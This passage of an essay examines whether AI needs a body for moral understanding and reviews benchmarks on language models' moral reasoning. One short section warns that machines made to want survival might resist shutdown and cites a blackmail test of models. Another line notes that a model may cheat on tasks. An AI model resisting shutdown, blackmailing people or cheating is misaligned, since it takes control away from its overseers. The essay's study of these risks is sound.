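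The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings matched a person's as closely as another person's would. GPT-4 showed no detectable shortfall on any of the seven features that don't name a sense or movement, such as excitement and size. It also showed none on four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. The other three models fell short on every sense and every kind of movement. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in features related to vision, which suggests that the images helped, although the two models also differ in other ways.

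GPT-4's ratings for touch and for hand and arm movements agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with each other, though it has no body. This may be because a model that has learned from millions of writers gives something like an average answer, and an average usually agrees with individuals better than one individual agrees with another. For morality, the most relevant feature is probably whether a word refers to something good or bad. Models rated this well, and even GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's. The nurse's decision depends on ideas such as deceiving someone and running out of time, and hardly at all on torso movements.

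Newer models did much worse on a test that gave them less help. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal associations. Over 293 words, the best model's pattern of answers correlated at only about 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models were no better. But when the researchers asked for ratings on 14 named dimensions, including emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76, not far below the human ceiling of about 0.87.

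So models can connect an abstract word with feelings when asked about them, but they are less likely than people to bring feelings up themselves. This could matter on the ward, where nobody asks the nurse how much the man's question has to do with fear. It is less clear that the gap comes from lacking a body. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models resembled people somewhat more before post-training, and since models have no body at either stage, lacking one can't explain that change. Some of the gap may instead come from training models to answer like a reference book. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the earlier versions needed worked examples to do the task at all.

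### Judging from inside the scene

Rating words is very different from deciding what to do at a bedside. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing such decisions by showing a model a scene from the viewpoint of someone in it. It uses clips from cameras that people wore during everyday activities, and contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about what the wearer should do next and why. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the preferred answer is to get to dry ground before helping.

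Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, chose both the right action and the right reason 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with the video (45.3 per cent) than with a written description of it (30.7 per cent), though a weaker model had written the description. When the researchers classified the models' mistakes on 100 questions, over 70 per cent were errors about norms and under 25 per cent were errors of perception. This suggests that the models usually identified what was happening but misjudged how to respond to it.

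Lazar and his group doubted EgoNormia's answer key. A model had drafted the options, and two people had then checked each question. For their own project, *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) annotated 190 of the clips from scratch, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. They also graded EgoNormia's answers and often disagreed with them. Some answers skipped to a later step, and others centred on a conspicuous object. In one clip, the wearer is halfway through mowing a strip of lawn, and EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings. The human score of 92.4 per cent doesn't settle the dispute, because people can agree on the best of five options without thinking it is what anyone should do.

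In NoRA, a model proposes its own actions instead of choosing from a list. It also lists the visible facts and gives reasons that connect them to the actions. One part of its score measures how well its actions and facts match the annotators', and the other measures how well it attaches the right facts and reasons to each action. The score is the geometric mean of the two, so a bad result on either part sharply lowers the total. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the twelve models tested, with 0.385 out of 1.

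Li and colleagues warn against reading this low score as a percentage of competence. They asked three people what they would do in 30 of the clips, and those people's actions matched the annotators' at 0.257, lower than any of the twelve models scored for its chosen action on the full set. The people watched video rather than still frames and gave brief answers, so the comparison was not fair. Still, normal adults can evidently score low. Lazar himself says the project can't support definitive claims about how well models judge norms by sight.

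Having a body also gives someone a position in the scene. The nurse never has to work out which of the people in the room she is. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models photographs of several people, told each model that it was standing where the camera was, and asked what it could do next. For a photograph of a baseball game taken from behind home plate, where the umpire stands, Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, which the batter was already doing. GPT-5.4, the best model, answered 66.1 per cent of the questions correctly, while a person who tried 200 of them got 94.5 per cent.

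The researchers also added an answer option to 543 of EgoNormia's questions. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 32.4 per cent when the option described what another person in the clip was doing, but only to 62.6 per cent when it described an action from an unrelated clip.

Of all the failures in these experiments, this one looks most like one that a body would cure, since an animal that confused its neighbour's movements with its own wouldn't survive long. But Qwen3.5, which has no body, improved from 29.0 to 75.2 per cent after training on similar questions, whereas training on ordinary first-person material made all five of the tested models worse. Systems seem able to learn a sense of where they are standing in more than one way. That sense also matters morally only occasionally. For example, a colleague can advise the nurse by telephone without being on the ward.

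### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

According to the somatic marker hypothesis, which Antonio Damasio presented in *Descartes' Error* (1994), bodily reactions help people choose by marking some options as bad before they have thought them through. Suppose the nurse once told a patient a comforting lie, he found out, and her stomach turned at the look on his face. Her brain links that kind of situation with that bodily state. When she later considers a similar lie, her brain partly recreates the state, and the lie starts to feel wrong. She can still reason about what to do, but she has fewer options to consider.

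The main evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their occasional fines total $1,250 for every ten cards, leaving the player with a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card, and their fines total $250 for every ten cards, leaving a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whose moral judgments are also unusual, keep returning to the $100 decks.

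In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid it, while they still couldn't explain what was wrong with it. Their bodies seemed to respond to the risk before they consciously understood it. The patients didn't sweat in advance.

Later experiments weakened this interpretation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions in 2004 and found that those who chose well usually knew by then which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins. When they rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, the patients did as well as anyone else, so they may have had trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Heims, Critchley and colleagues found that people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that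 prevents most of the usual changes in sweating and heart rate, did no worse at the task than healthy people.

Damasio has a reply to this last result. He had always allowed that the brain can skip the body and simulate the state it would have been in, which he calls the "as-if body loop". This may save the hypothesis, but it removes most of the argument for needing a body. If a simulated signal works as well, a machine needs only some quick, learned indication of which options tend to turn out badly. Chess programs have long had something similar, a number that estimates how good a position is without any signal from a body.

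A somatic marker is also only as reliable as the experience that formed it. If a nurse's patients never discover her comforting lies, her gut feeling will favor lying again.

### Bitter drinks and clean hands

For a few years, psychologists seemed to have more direct evidence that the body affects moral judgment. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged wrongdoing less harshly after reading words about cleanliness or washing their hands. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet one or water, and those who had the bitter drink judged wrongdoing more harshly. This fit Prinz's view that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. Earlier work had also found an effect in the opposite direction, in which copying out a story about wrongdoing made people keener on cleaning products.

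These findings mostly failed when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people:

- David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both cleanliness experiments in 2014, with 208 and 126 people, and found no effect. Schnall objected that many participants had given the harshest possible ratings, which can hide a difference. But a treatment that makes people more lenient should still have room to work.
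- Brian Earp and colleagues tried the experiment with cleaning products three times in 2014, in Britain, the United States and India. It failed each time.
- Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies of unrelated disgust in 2015. On average it made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, and the effect disappeared when they corrected for studies that probably went unpublished.
- Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the bitter drink at 11 sites in 2020. Among 1,137 people, it didn't make judgments harsher.

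All of these studies used bodily states that had nothing to do with the act people were judging. The failed replications remove the evidence that a bodily state can change a moral judgement by itself. They leave open the possibility that disgust at a colleague's cruelty affects how people judge her, since that disgust is a response to the cruelty. GPT-4.1 has no body, yet it showed an effect much like the one the psychologists had been looking for. It judged other people's behaviour far more harshly after reading an unpleasant and irrelevant passage.

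### Giving a damn

John Haugeland, an American philosopher, wrote in 1979 about what it takes to understand a story, and argued that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought a reader can follow a story about humiliation only if they are capable of being humiliated, and have a sense of who they are and a stake in remaining that person. In his view, a machine with nothing at stake could at best process the sentences without understanding the story.

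Haugeland requires a self with something to lose, but that self needn't have a body that can die. An immortal who could be disgraced would meet this requirement. The nurse might lose her self-respect by lying to the man, without any harm to her body.

Enactivists, a group of philosophers and scientists, trace the origin of caring to life itself. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson used the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A sugar molecule has no value in itself, but it is food for the bacterium, which has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart. Enactivists call this sense-making. On their view, some things are good or bad for an organism simply because it is alive, whereas nothing is good or bad for an ordinary computer, because it doesn't have to keep itself in existence.

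Giovanna Colombetti and Steve Torrance extended this approach to ethics in 2009, arguing that much of what matters morally arises between people as they interact. When the nurse sits down, what the man says next depends on how long she waits and whether she glances at the door. He may not really be asking about the telephone, and neither of them will know until they have talked for a while. Their account describes such a conversation well and counts against advice that someone works out in advance from a written summary, but it doesn't exclude a machine that can talk and listen.

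The harder problem for enactivists is to explain how having needs, as the bacterium does, leads to concern for others, as the nurse has. Nobody thinks the bacterium is concerned about its neighbours, so something more is required. The usual candidates are a nervous system, emotions and a social life. People can then reasonably ask whether these would produce concern for others without a metabolism.

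In *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue* (2020), Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor argue that the usual tools for making AI behave, such as utility functions and preferences, have no ethical content of their own. They think very capable systems will be reliably safe only if they have something like a virtuous character. By "embodied" virtue they mainly mean virtue that is part of what one is, rather than virtue in a body. If they are right, a machine might not need a body to have the character that safety requires.

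### Machines that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio propose building vulnerable robots from soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot would have to keep its internal conditions within safe limits, as an animal does with its temperature, and a sharp corner could tear it. Information about its own condition would act as something like feeling and give it a reason to prefer some situations to others.

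Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, put the idea in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards (*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, 2025). In this framework, an agent's sensors turn the state of the world into an observation, its policy turns the observation into an intention, and its actuators turn the intention into an action, which affects the world's next state.

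Christov-Moore and colleagues add two conditions named after ideas of Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the world, so events can change them. "Being-towards-death" means that unless the agent spends energy to avoid it, it drifts towards states it can never leave. They use these conditions to define the other quantities, which a delivery robot on the nurse's ward can illustrate.

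| Quantity | Definition | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | A state that no action can lead out of | A fall has destroyed its control board |
| Sensitivity | How far states of the world can directly change its sensors, policy or actuators | Spilt soup clouds its camera |
| Integrity | Its ability to avoid terminal states, given the current condition of its parts | It can still see the stairs and stop |
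| Health | The probability that it will keep its integrity over some period | It has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the week |
| Vulnerability | How far changes to its parts make a terminal state more likely | With a cloudy camera, it may miss the top step |
| Homeostasis | The ability of its policy to maintain its integrity over time | It goes for cleaning before its camera gets too dirty |
| Empowerment | How much its actions influence future states over some period, plus how well it can predict what it will then observe | It can open doors and use the lift, and knows where they lead |

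They give these definitions in words, but the first part of empowerment has an older mathematical version. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about the state it ends up in. If the robot can reliably reach any of eight rooms in the next ten minutes, its empowerment over that time is log₂ 8, or three bits. If someone shuts it in a cupboard, it can end up in only one place, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero.

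In a terminal state, every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. An agent that keeps its empowerment high will therefore tend to avoid terminal states, and its control over its surroundings will help it deal with threats and repair damage. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent that tries to keep going therefore has a reason to seek control, which they call a will-to-power, after Friedrich Nietzsche. The length of the period matters, because sleep reduces an animal's control for a night but preserves it for years. In their account, the agent's prediction that its integrity will fall works as a negative signal. If the agent can't quickly put things right, the signal becomes a kind of stress, which prompts it to revise its policy or its picture of the world.

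### From self-preservation to concern for others

At this point the robot looks after only itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest several ways concern for others could follow. An agent that has learned to model its own body can reuse the model to understand other bodies, and its interests may come to overlap with theirs. Agents that cooperate often gain more control than they would have alone. And since every agent eventually dies, it might extend its striving beyond its own death by helping others survive. The paper is a research proposal and contains no simulations. They also concede that control can be zero-sum, since an agent that forces another to serve it gains control at the other's expense.

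All of these suggestions fit the case of the dying man poorly. He can't help the nurse in return, and he will die long before she does, so he can't carry on anything of hers. An accurate model of his fear would help a robot comfort him, but it would help just as much with finding the lie that quiets him fastest. Self-preservation gives an agent reasons to look after partners who are useful and likely to survive, but those reasons don't extend to a patient on his last night.

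Naoto Yoshida and Man tested part of this in simulations in 2024. Their agents had to maintain their own internal condition and could help a partner do the same. They helped only when the researchers coupled the two conditions, so that the partner's distress directly lowered the agent's own well-being. Being able to observe the partner's condition was not enough. The environments were very simple, but the result fits the idea that self-preservation leads to concern for oneself and that concern for others needs a separate cause.

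Man and Damasio seem to accept that vulnerability doesn't produce empathy by itself. They suggest two provisional rules for a well-behaved robot, to feel good and to feel empathy, and the second would be unnecessary if vulnerability were enough.

Evolution and upbringing probably link other people's condition to a person's own goals. Parents who weren't bothered by their babies' crying left fewer descendants. Engineers could build a similar link by making a patient's condition count in a machine's goals, without making the machine mortal or giving it any condition of its own to protect. A defender of vulnerable machines might object that the patient's distress would be only a number to the machine, but the delivery robot's battery charge is also only a number to the robot.

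Making machines want to survive is also dangerous, because they might resist being switched off. Anthropic's blackmail test gave models a chance to do that. Even in people, having something to lose can distort moral judgment as easily as inform it. For example, a nurse who is afraid of losing her job has a reason to tell patients whatever keeps the ward quiet.

### A robot that feels nothing

Suppose a hospital puts a capable language model into a soft robot that has every quantity in the table but feels nothing. The model would gain a good deal from this body. It could hear the man's voice catch and see that he hasn't touched his supper, instead of relying on someone else's summary. A camera and a microphone by the bed would provide much of the same information, but only the robot could sit with him, hold the telephone and fetch the son from the car park.

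The robot would also live among people who could correct it, but that doesn't guarantee it would learn. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary rule, where everyone could see who was punished for breaking it. The best model later completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 per cent of cases. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being punished themselves, but they learned little from seeing others punished.

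The robot might still not care about the man. A low battery would change what it did, and so would his distress if engineers had linked the two, but Haugeland would presumably still ask whether it gave a damn. Many enactivists would reject the example. They think anything that truly keeps itself alive already has at least a dim point of view, so a robot that feels nothing can only be imitating life. On that view, a living body matters because it brings feeling with it. If a program on a server could feel without being alive, this argument would give no reason to think it couldn't care.

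## Whether language models grasp moral reasons or reproduce them

A nurse who types the dying man's case into a language model will probably get good advice: not to lie, to sit down with him and to offer to ring his son. The reply may add that he is still deciding what to do about his son. This advice alone doesn't show that the model has grasped the reason. Chaplains, doctors and ethicists have written a great deal about lying to dying patients, and a model that had only learned how such writing usually goes could produce the same advice.

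### Performance and competence

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguished moral performance from moral competence in *Nature* in 2026. Performance is producing morally appropriate answers, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). People's ratings of moral advice, which often favor AI over humans, measure performance rather than competence.

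Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that a model's answers may mirror patterns in its training data without any ethical reasoning behind them. The model might have memorised a discussion of the very case in the question, or it might apply a familiar form of argument to a case it doesn't fit. The nurse also learned much of what she knows from other people's words, so learning from text isn't itself the problem. If a model had learned patterns that carried over correctly to unfamiliar cases, it would be more like the program that calculates falling times than the one that looks them up.

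Adversarial tests therefore use cases where a copied answer would be wrong. One example in *Nature* concerns a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son will bring up a child who is genetically his half-sibling. This looks a little like incest, which is widely condemned in the training data. But no relatives have sex, and the child's genetic parents aren't related, so the main objections to incest don't apply. A model that raises them anyway is probably responding to the superficial resemblance. If it grasps the reasons, its answer should instead address issues such as whether anyone felt pressured to agree and what the family will tell the child. The example is less useful now that it has been published, because later models may train on discussions of it, so testers will have to keep inventing new ones.

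Confirmatory tests are meant to provide positive evidence that a model's answers depend on the right considerations. Testers change both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a case. For example, deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. On the ward, testers could change what the man will do with the nurse's answer. If he has already dictated a forgiving letter to his son and only wonders whether the phone has rung, a false yes takes less away from him, though it may still be wrong. The model's reasons should change accordingly, but nothing should change if he is in bed six instead of bed four. Testers would also vary the format, because in one experiment models gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to write a brief reply instead of choosing from a list.

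May doubts that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Researchers have done little to test this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models. Researchers asked models to justify their verdicts in 33 of the papers, but did not check in any of them whether the verdicts rested on those justifications. A model might say that the lie is wrong because the man is still deciding, even though it would have given the same verdict if he had decided long ago.

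### Philosophers' marking criteria

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *MoReBench* to score the reasoning in an answer rather than its verdict. They recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. One is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. In others, an AI must decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point and weighted from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for something a good answer must avoid. A second expert and the research team reviewed each list.

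For the dying man, a list might give three points for noticing that he is still making up his mind and one for mentioning that he could find out about the lie. It might deduct three for advising the nurse to sedate him until he stops asking. Answers with opposite verdicts could both score well. Chiu and colleagues checked this by having experts argue for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and found no significant difference between the two sides' scores.

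OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b then marked 14 models, mainly on the reasoning they wrote out before answering. The models met about 80 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only about half of the others, and they did worst at weighing conflicting considerations. Qwen3-235B, the best at weighing, met 65 per cent of those criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27 per cent. Scores on tests of mathematics and programming didn't predict these results, which is consistent with Aristotle's view that young people can be good at mathematics but lack practical wisdom.

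Gemini may have scored low because the judge read only a summary of its reasoning. Companies such as Google usually release only summaries, which can leave out points from the full reasoning. When *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) scored finished answers against the same criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13 models.

### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar also thought the philosophers and the models had been doing different tasks. The philosophers had listed every consideration that mattered, whereas the models had written an answer, and good answers leave things out. Giving the nurse 23 considerations while the man waited would be poor advice. So Zhu and Lazar gave seven models the philosophers' instructions for 100 of the dilemmas, and used GPT-oss-120b to check whether each point on the philosopher's list also appeared on the model's.

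| Model | Score for its list of criteria | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 (7B) | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three large models' lists captured between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' content, weighted by importance, although their open answers scored only 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were needlessly hard to meet. Some combined several demands or assumed a particular line of argument, contrary to the instructions. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria to be more general, the average score for open answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. In his essay, Lazar concludes that competence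 at reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

Zhu and Lazar are probably right that a score of 70 per cent doesn't show poor reasoning. The evidence that the models reason well is weaker, because small models did nearly as well as large ones. Mistral's 2023 model scored higher for its lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the moral knowledge and need better training to organise it in an answer.

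The test may also be too easy. A list of general advice, such as considering everyone affected, respecting people's choices and admitting uncertainty, would cover part of almost any dilemma. Researchers could check this by scoring each list against the wrong dilemma. If a list about the unappealing meal covered most of the criteria about scarce medicine, the high scores would mean little. The rewritten criteria raise the same worry, since vague answers can satisfy general criteria more easily. Under them, Gemma 3, which has only 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

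The models and the philosophers each listed points that the other missed, and the models had more than twice as many of these. But about 45 per cent of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or describing the dilemma in a balanced way. On the consequences of an act, the philosophers had slightly more extra points than the models.

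Automated judges did most of the marking. In the original study, GPT-oss-120b scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, which is decent but leaves room for many mistakes. In the reanalysis, GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique to each list, and its own lists ranked first, with 4.4 points that the philosophers had missed for every one that only the philosophers had. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 2.9. GPT-5.4 may have deserved first place, but its role in the marking makes the result harder to trust.

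### Mature language

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that models have only learned to sound morally mature. They gave six well-known dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Other models classified the answers by Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, the highest of which involve appeals to general principles. About 86 per cent of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20 per cent for people. Small models scored almost as high as large ones, and the stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage. They call the whole pattern "moral ventriloquism".

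Most of this is compatible with understanding. Kasat and colleagues expected models that truly reason to advance through the stages as they get larger, as children do with age, but that expectation is about how an ability develops. They also argue that a system that gives the same output for different problems isn't reasoning about them. However, mainly the stage labels stayed the same. A model could appeal to a patient's right to the truth in one dilemma and to the point of keeping promises in another, and both answers would count as the same stage.

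The comparison with people is also weak. It relies partly on the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, which didn't sort anyone's reasons into Kohlberg's stages. As Kasat and colleagues admit, companies train models to use much the same language that defines the top stages, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

The mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence against understanding, because someone who understands a reason should be able to draw the right conclusion from it. But Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices, and thought someone could argue for or against Heinz stealing the drug at any stage. The researchers had to assume what a more mature person would choose in order to assign a choice to a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained to reason at length.

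Kasat and colleagues propose a better test, using dilemmas where the most high-minded answer recommends the wrong act. The woman with dementia who asks where her husband is would be a good case, because a speech about truth and dignity might persuade a nurse to tell her every evening that he is dead.

### Wording that shouldn't matter and facts that might

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found a clearer failure in 2025. They gave realistic dilemmas to several hundred Americans and to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, and the models preferred inaction even more strongly. Unlike the people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". Suppose a nurse asks whether she should ring the son without the man's permission, and a model answers no. If she then asks whether she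 should refrain from ringing the son and it answers no again, its two answers contradict each other, though the facts are the same. The researchers compared models with and without post-training and traced these biases mainly to post-training.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments didn't hold up.

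A label can't be a moral reason, so these answers depended partly on something other than reasons. Reasons may still have played a part, just as a thermometer that reads too high in direct sunlight still responds to temperature. How much the thermometer's error matters depends on its size relative to the differences being measured. Similarly, a bias that changes the answer only in close cases is much less serious than one that reverses the advice in a case like the nurse's.

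In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how language models respond to changes known to sway people. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader because nothing else will save its hostages. They then spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family. To cancel out the effects of labels and order, they collected 60 answers to each version from each of 22 models, which ranged from small open models to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

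Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect on the models. In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, it had the smallest effect, raising support for breaking the rule by about 8 points, while putting family members at risk raised it by about 12. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the changes as people did.

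These results show that the models' answers change, but they don't establish whether the answers should change. Spelling out a benefit that was already obvious adds no new fact, so an ideal judge might ignore it. Saying that one of the hostages is your daughter does add a fact, though philosophers disagree about whether it could justify a killing. A large shift might therefore indicate understanding in one dilemma and distraction in another, and people's shifts are no better as a standard. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, which could mean that they are steadier or that they are more rigid about rules. To find out which, researchers would have to decide beforehand which changes to a dilemma matter, and accept more than one answer where reasonable people or cultures disagree.

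### Moral concepts inside the model

Another approach is to look at the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For care, the method went roughly like this:

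1. They gave the model about 200 short scenarios about care, and similar sets about the other concerns, and recorded its internal numbers at the end of each scenario.
2. They averaged the numbers for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for the others. The difference is a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, which should point towards care.
3. They gave the model Reddit posts that people had already labelled by moral concern, and measured how far each post's numbers lay along that direction. Posts about care tended to lie further along it than other posts.
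4. While the model answered a questionnaire about moral values, they added the direction to its internal numbers. It then agreed more with statements about care. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect.

Before post-training, the directions picked out the right posts for all five concerns in all seven models. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers to the questionnaire changed roughly in proportion to how much of the direction the researchers added. Post-training strengthened some directions, such as care in the smaller Llama model, and weakened others, including all five in the smallest Qwen.

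Pretraining on text had already produced distinctions that partly match the ones people draw, and these distinctions affect what the models say. This is evidence against the idea that post-training merely teaches models to talk about morality. But some of the matches were weak. For every combination, a post about the relevant concern would outscore a comparison post more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

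Distinguishing moral topics is also far from grasping moral reasons. A torturer, for example, can probably tell suffering from unfairness. A model may agree more with statements about compassion simply because the researchers have made that topic more prominent, just as a person might after watching a film about it.

Internal evidence could be more informative if it targeted a particular reason. Suppose researchers found where a model represents the fact that the dying man is still deciding about his son. They could suppress that representation and see whether the model still advised against the lie. If it did, and gave his decision as the reason, the explanation would be suspect. If its advice changed here and in the case of the woman with the dog, but not in cases where nobody had a decision to make, that would be good evidence that the fact works as a reason in the model. It wouldn't show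 that the model cares about the man, but the abilities Hills describes don't require caring.

### Hills's list again

The evidence supports some of the six abilities much better than others.

| Ability | Evidence from language models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | GPT-oss-120b agreed fairly well with experts about which points an answer made | Shown for recognising a point, untested for seeing through a bad one |
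| Explain in one's own words | Judges found models' reasons about as good as the public's | Shown |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | Models do well in clear cases, but wording can reverse their verdicts in dilemmas | Doubtful in hard cases |
| Do so when the facts shift | Verdicts respond to changed details, but few tests separate the details that matter from those that don't | Doubtful |
| Get from the verdict to the right reason | Models list most of the considerations that philosophers list | Shown for finding candidates, doubtful for picking the right one |
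| Do so when the facts shift | Cases like the sperm donation test this, but researchers have run few such tests | Mostly untested |

Models seem best at the abilities that produce good moral prose, which are also the easiest to fake. The doubts are mainly about whether a model's reasons are connected to its verdicts. Finding the right reason is also harder than listing 20 possible ones, and the student nurse needs to know what was wrong with the lie. Lazar points out that current models can easily generate justifications for any side of a problem. A simple test is to tell a model that the lie was right, ask why, and see whether it objects. If it defends the lie as fluently as it would have condemned it, its explanations are poor evidence of understanding.

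Hills also requires a judgment as well as an explanation, and none of these experiments shows whether a model believes what it writes.

These failures may already be out of date. The newest models tested include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but not Claude Fable 5, a later model that Lazar mentions in his essay. The worst problems with wording appeared in models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well be more consistent. Better scores on the same kinds of test would do less to solve the facsimile problem, because newer models have had more opportunity to train on the tests.

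### Whether people would pass

Many people would fail some of these tests too, including any test that denies understanding to anyone who will argue for either side. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's. That year, Lars Hall and colleagues had 160 people fill in a survey about moral issues, then used a trick page to reverse the meaning of some of the statements. When the participants read their answers back, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

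Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can tell whether a score of 60 per cent on the philosophers' criteria is good without a human comparison. In a small comparison by Chiu and colleagues, experts who argued for opposite conclusions averaged 0.53 and 0.55, although they were trying to write high-quality answers of about 500 words. At face value, these averages are lower than the score of any of the 13 models that Zhu and Lazar tested. The comparison is rough, because Chiu and colleagues describe their scale inconsistently and longer answers tend to score higher. Still, it is more natural to conclude that the criteria reward thoroughness than that moral philosophers don't understand moral reasons.

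A standard that nearly every adult fails is too strict for machines as well. Moral understanding also seems to vary from case to case. A nurse can understand why she shouldn't lie to a dying man, even if hearing one trolley problem first would change her answer to another. Similarly, a model's confusion about (A) and (B) doesn't automatically show that it has misunderstood the nurse's case.

But the same score can be better evidence about a person than about a model. The nurse has read very little about lying to dying men, so if she handles an unfamiliar case well, she has almost certainly done some reasoning of her own. A model may have trained on hundreds of similar cases. This difference justifies giving models stranger questions, with more variations on each, but not a higher pass mark.

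## The step from moral judgment to action

A nurse can explain to a student why it would be wrong to lie to a dying man, then falsely tell the man that his son has called. On Hills's account, she understands why the lie is wrong, because nothing on the list requires her to act on that understanding. Aristotle would say that she lacks practical wisdom. Language models raise the same problem, since a model that gives excellent advice about honesty may cheat on its next task.

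### Command, cleverness and character

Aristotle separates judging from acting in chapter VI.10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He uses *sunesis*, usually translated as "understanding" or "comprehension", for the ability to judge well when someone else describes a practical problem. Practical wisdom deals with the same problems but is also prescriptive, because its purpose is to settle what to do. An ethicist who reviews the nurse's case a week later only has to judge it, whereas the nurse's judgment has to lead her to sit down beside the bed. Experiments in which models assess written cases test for *sunesis* at most.

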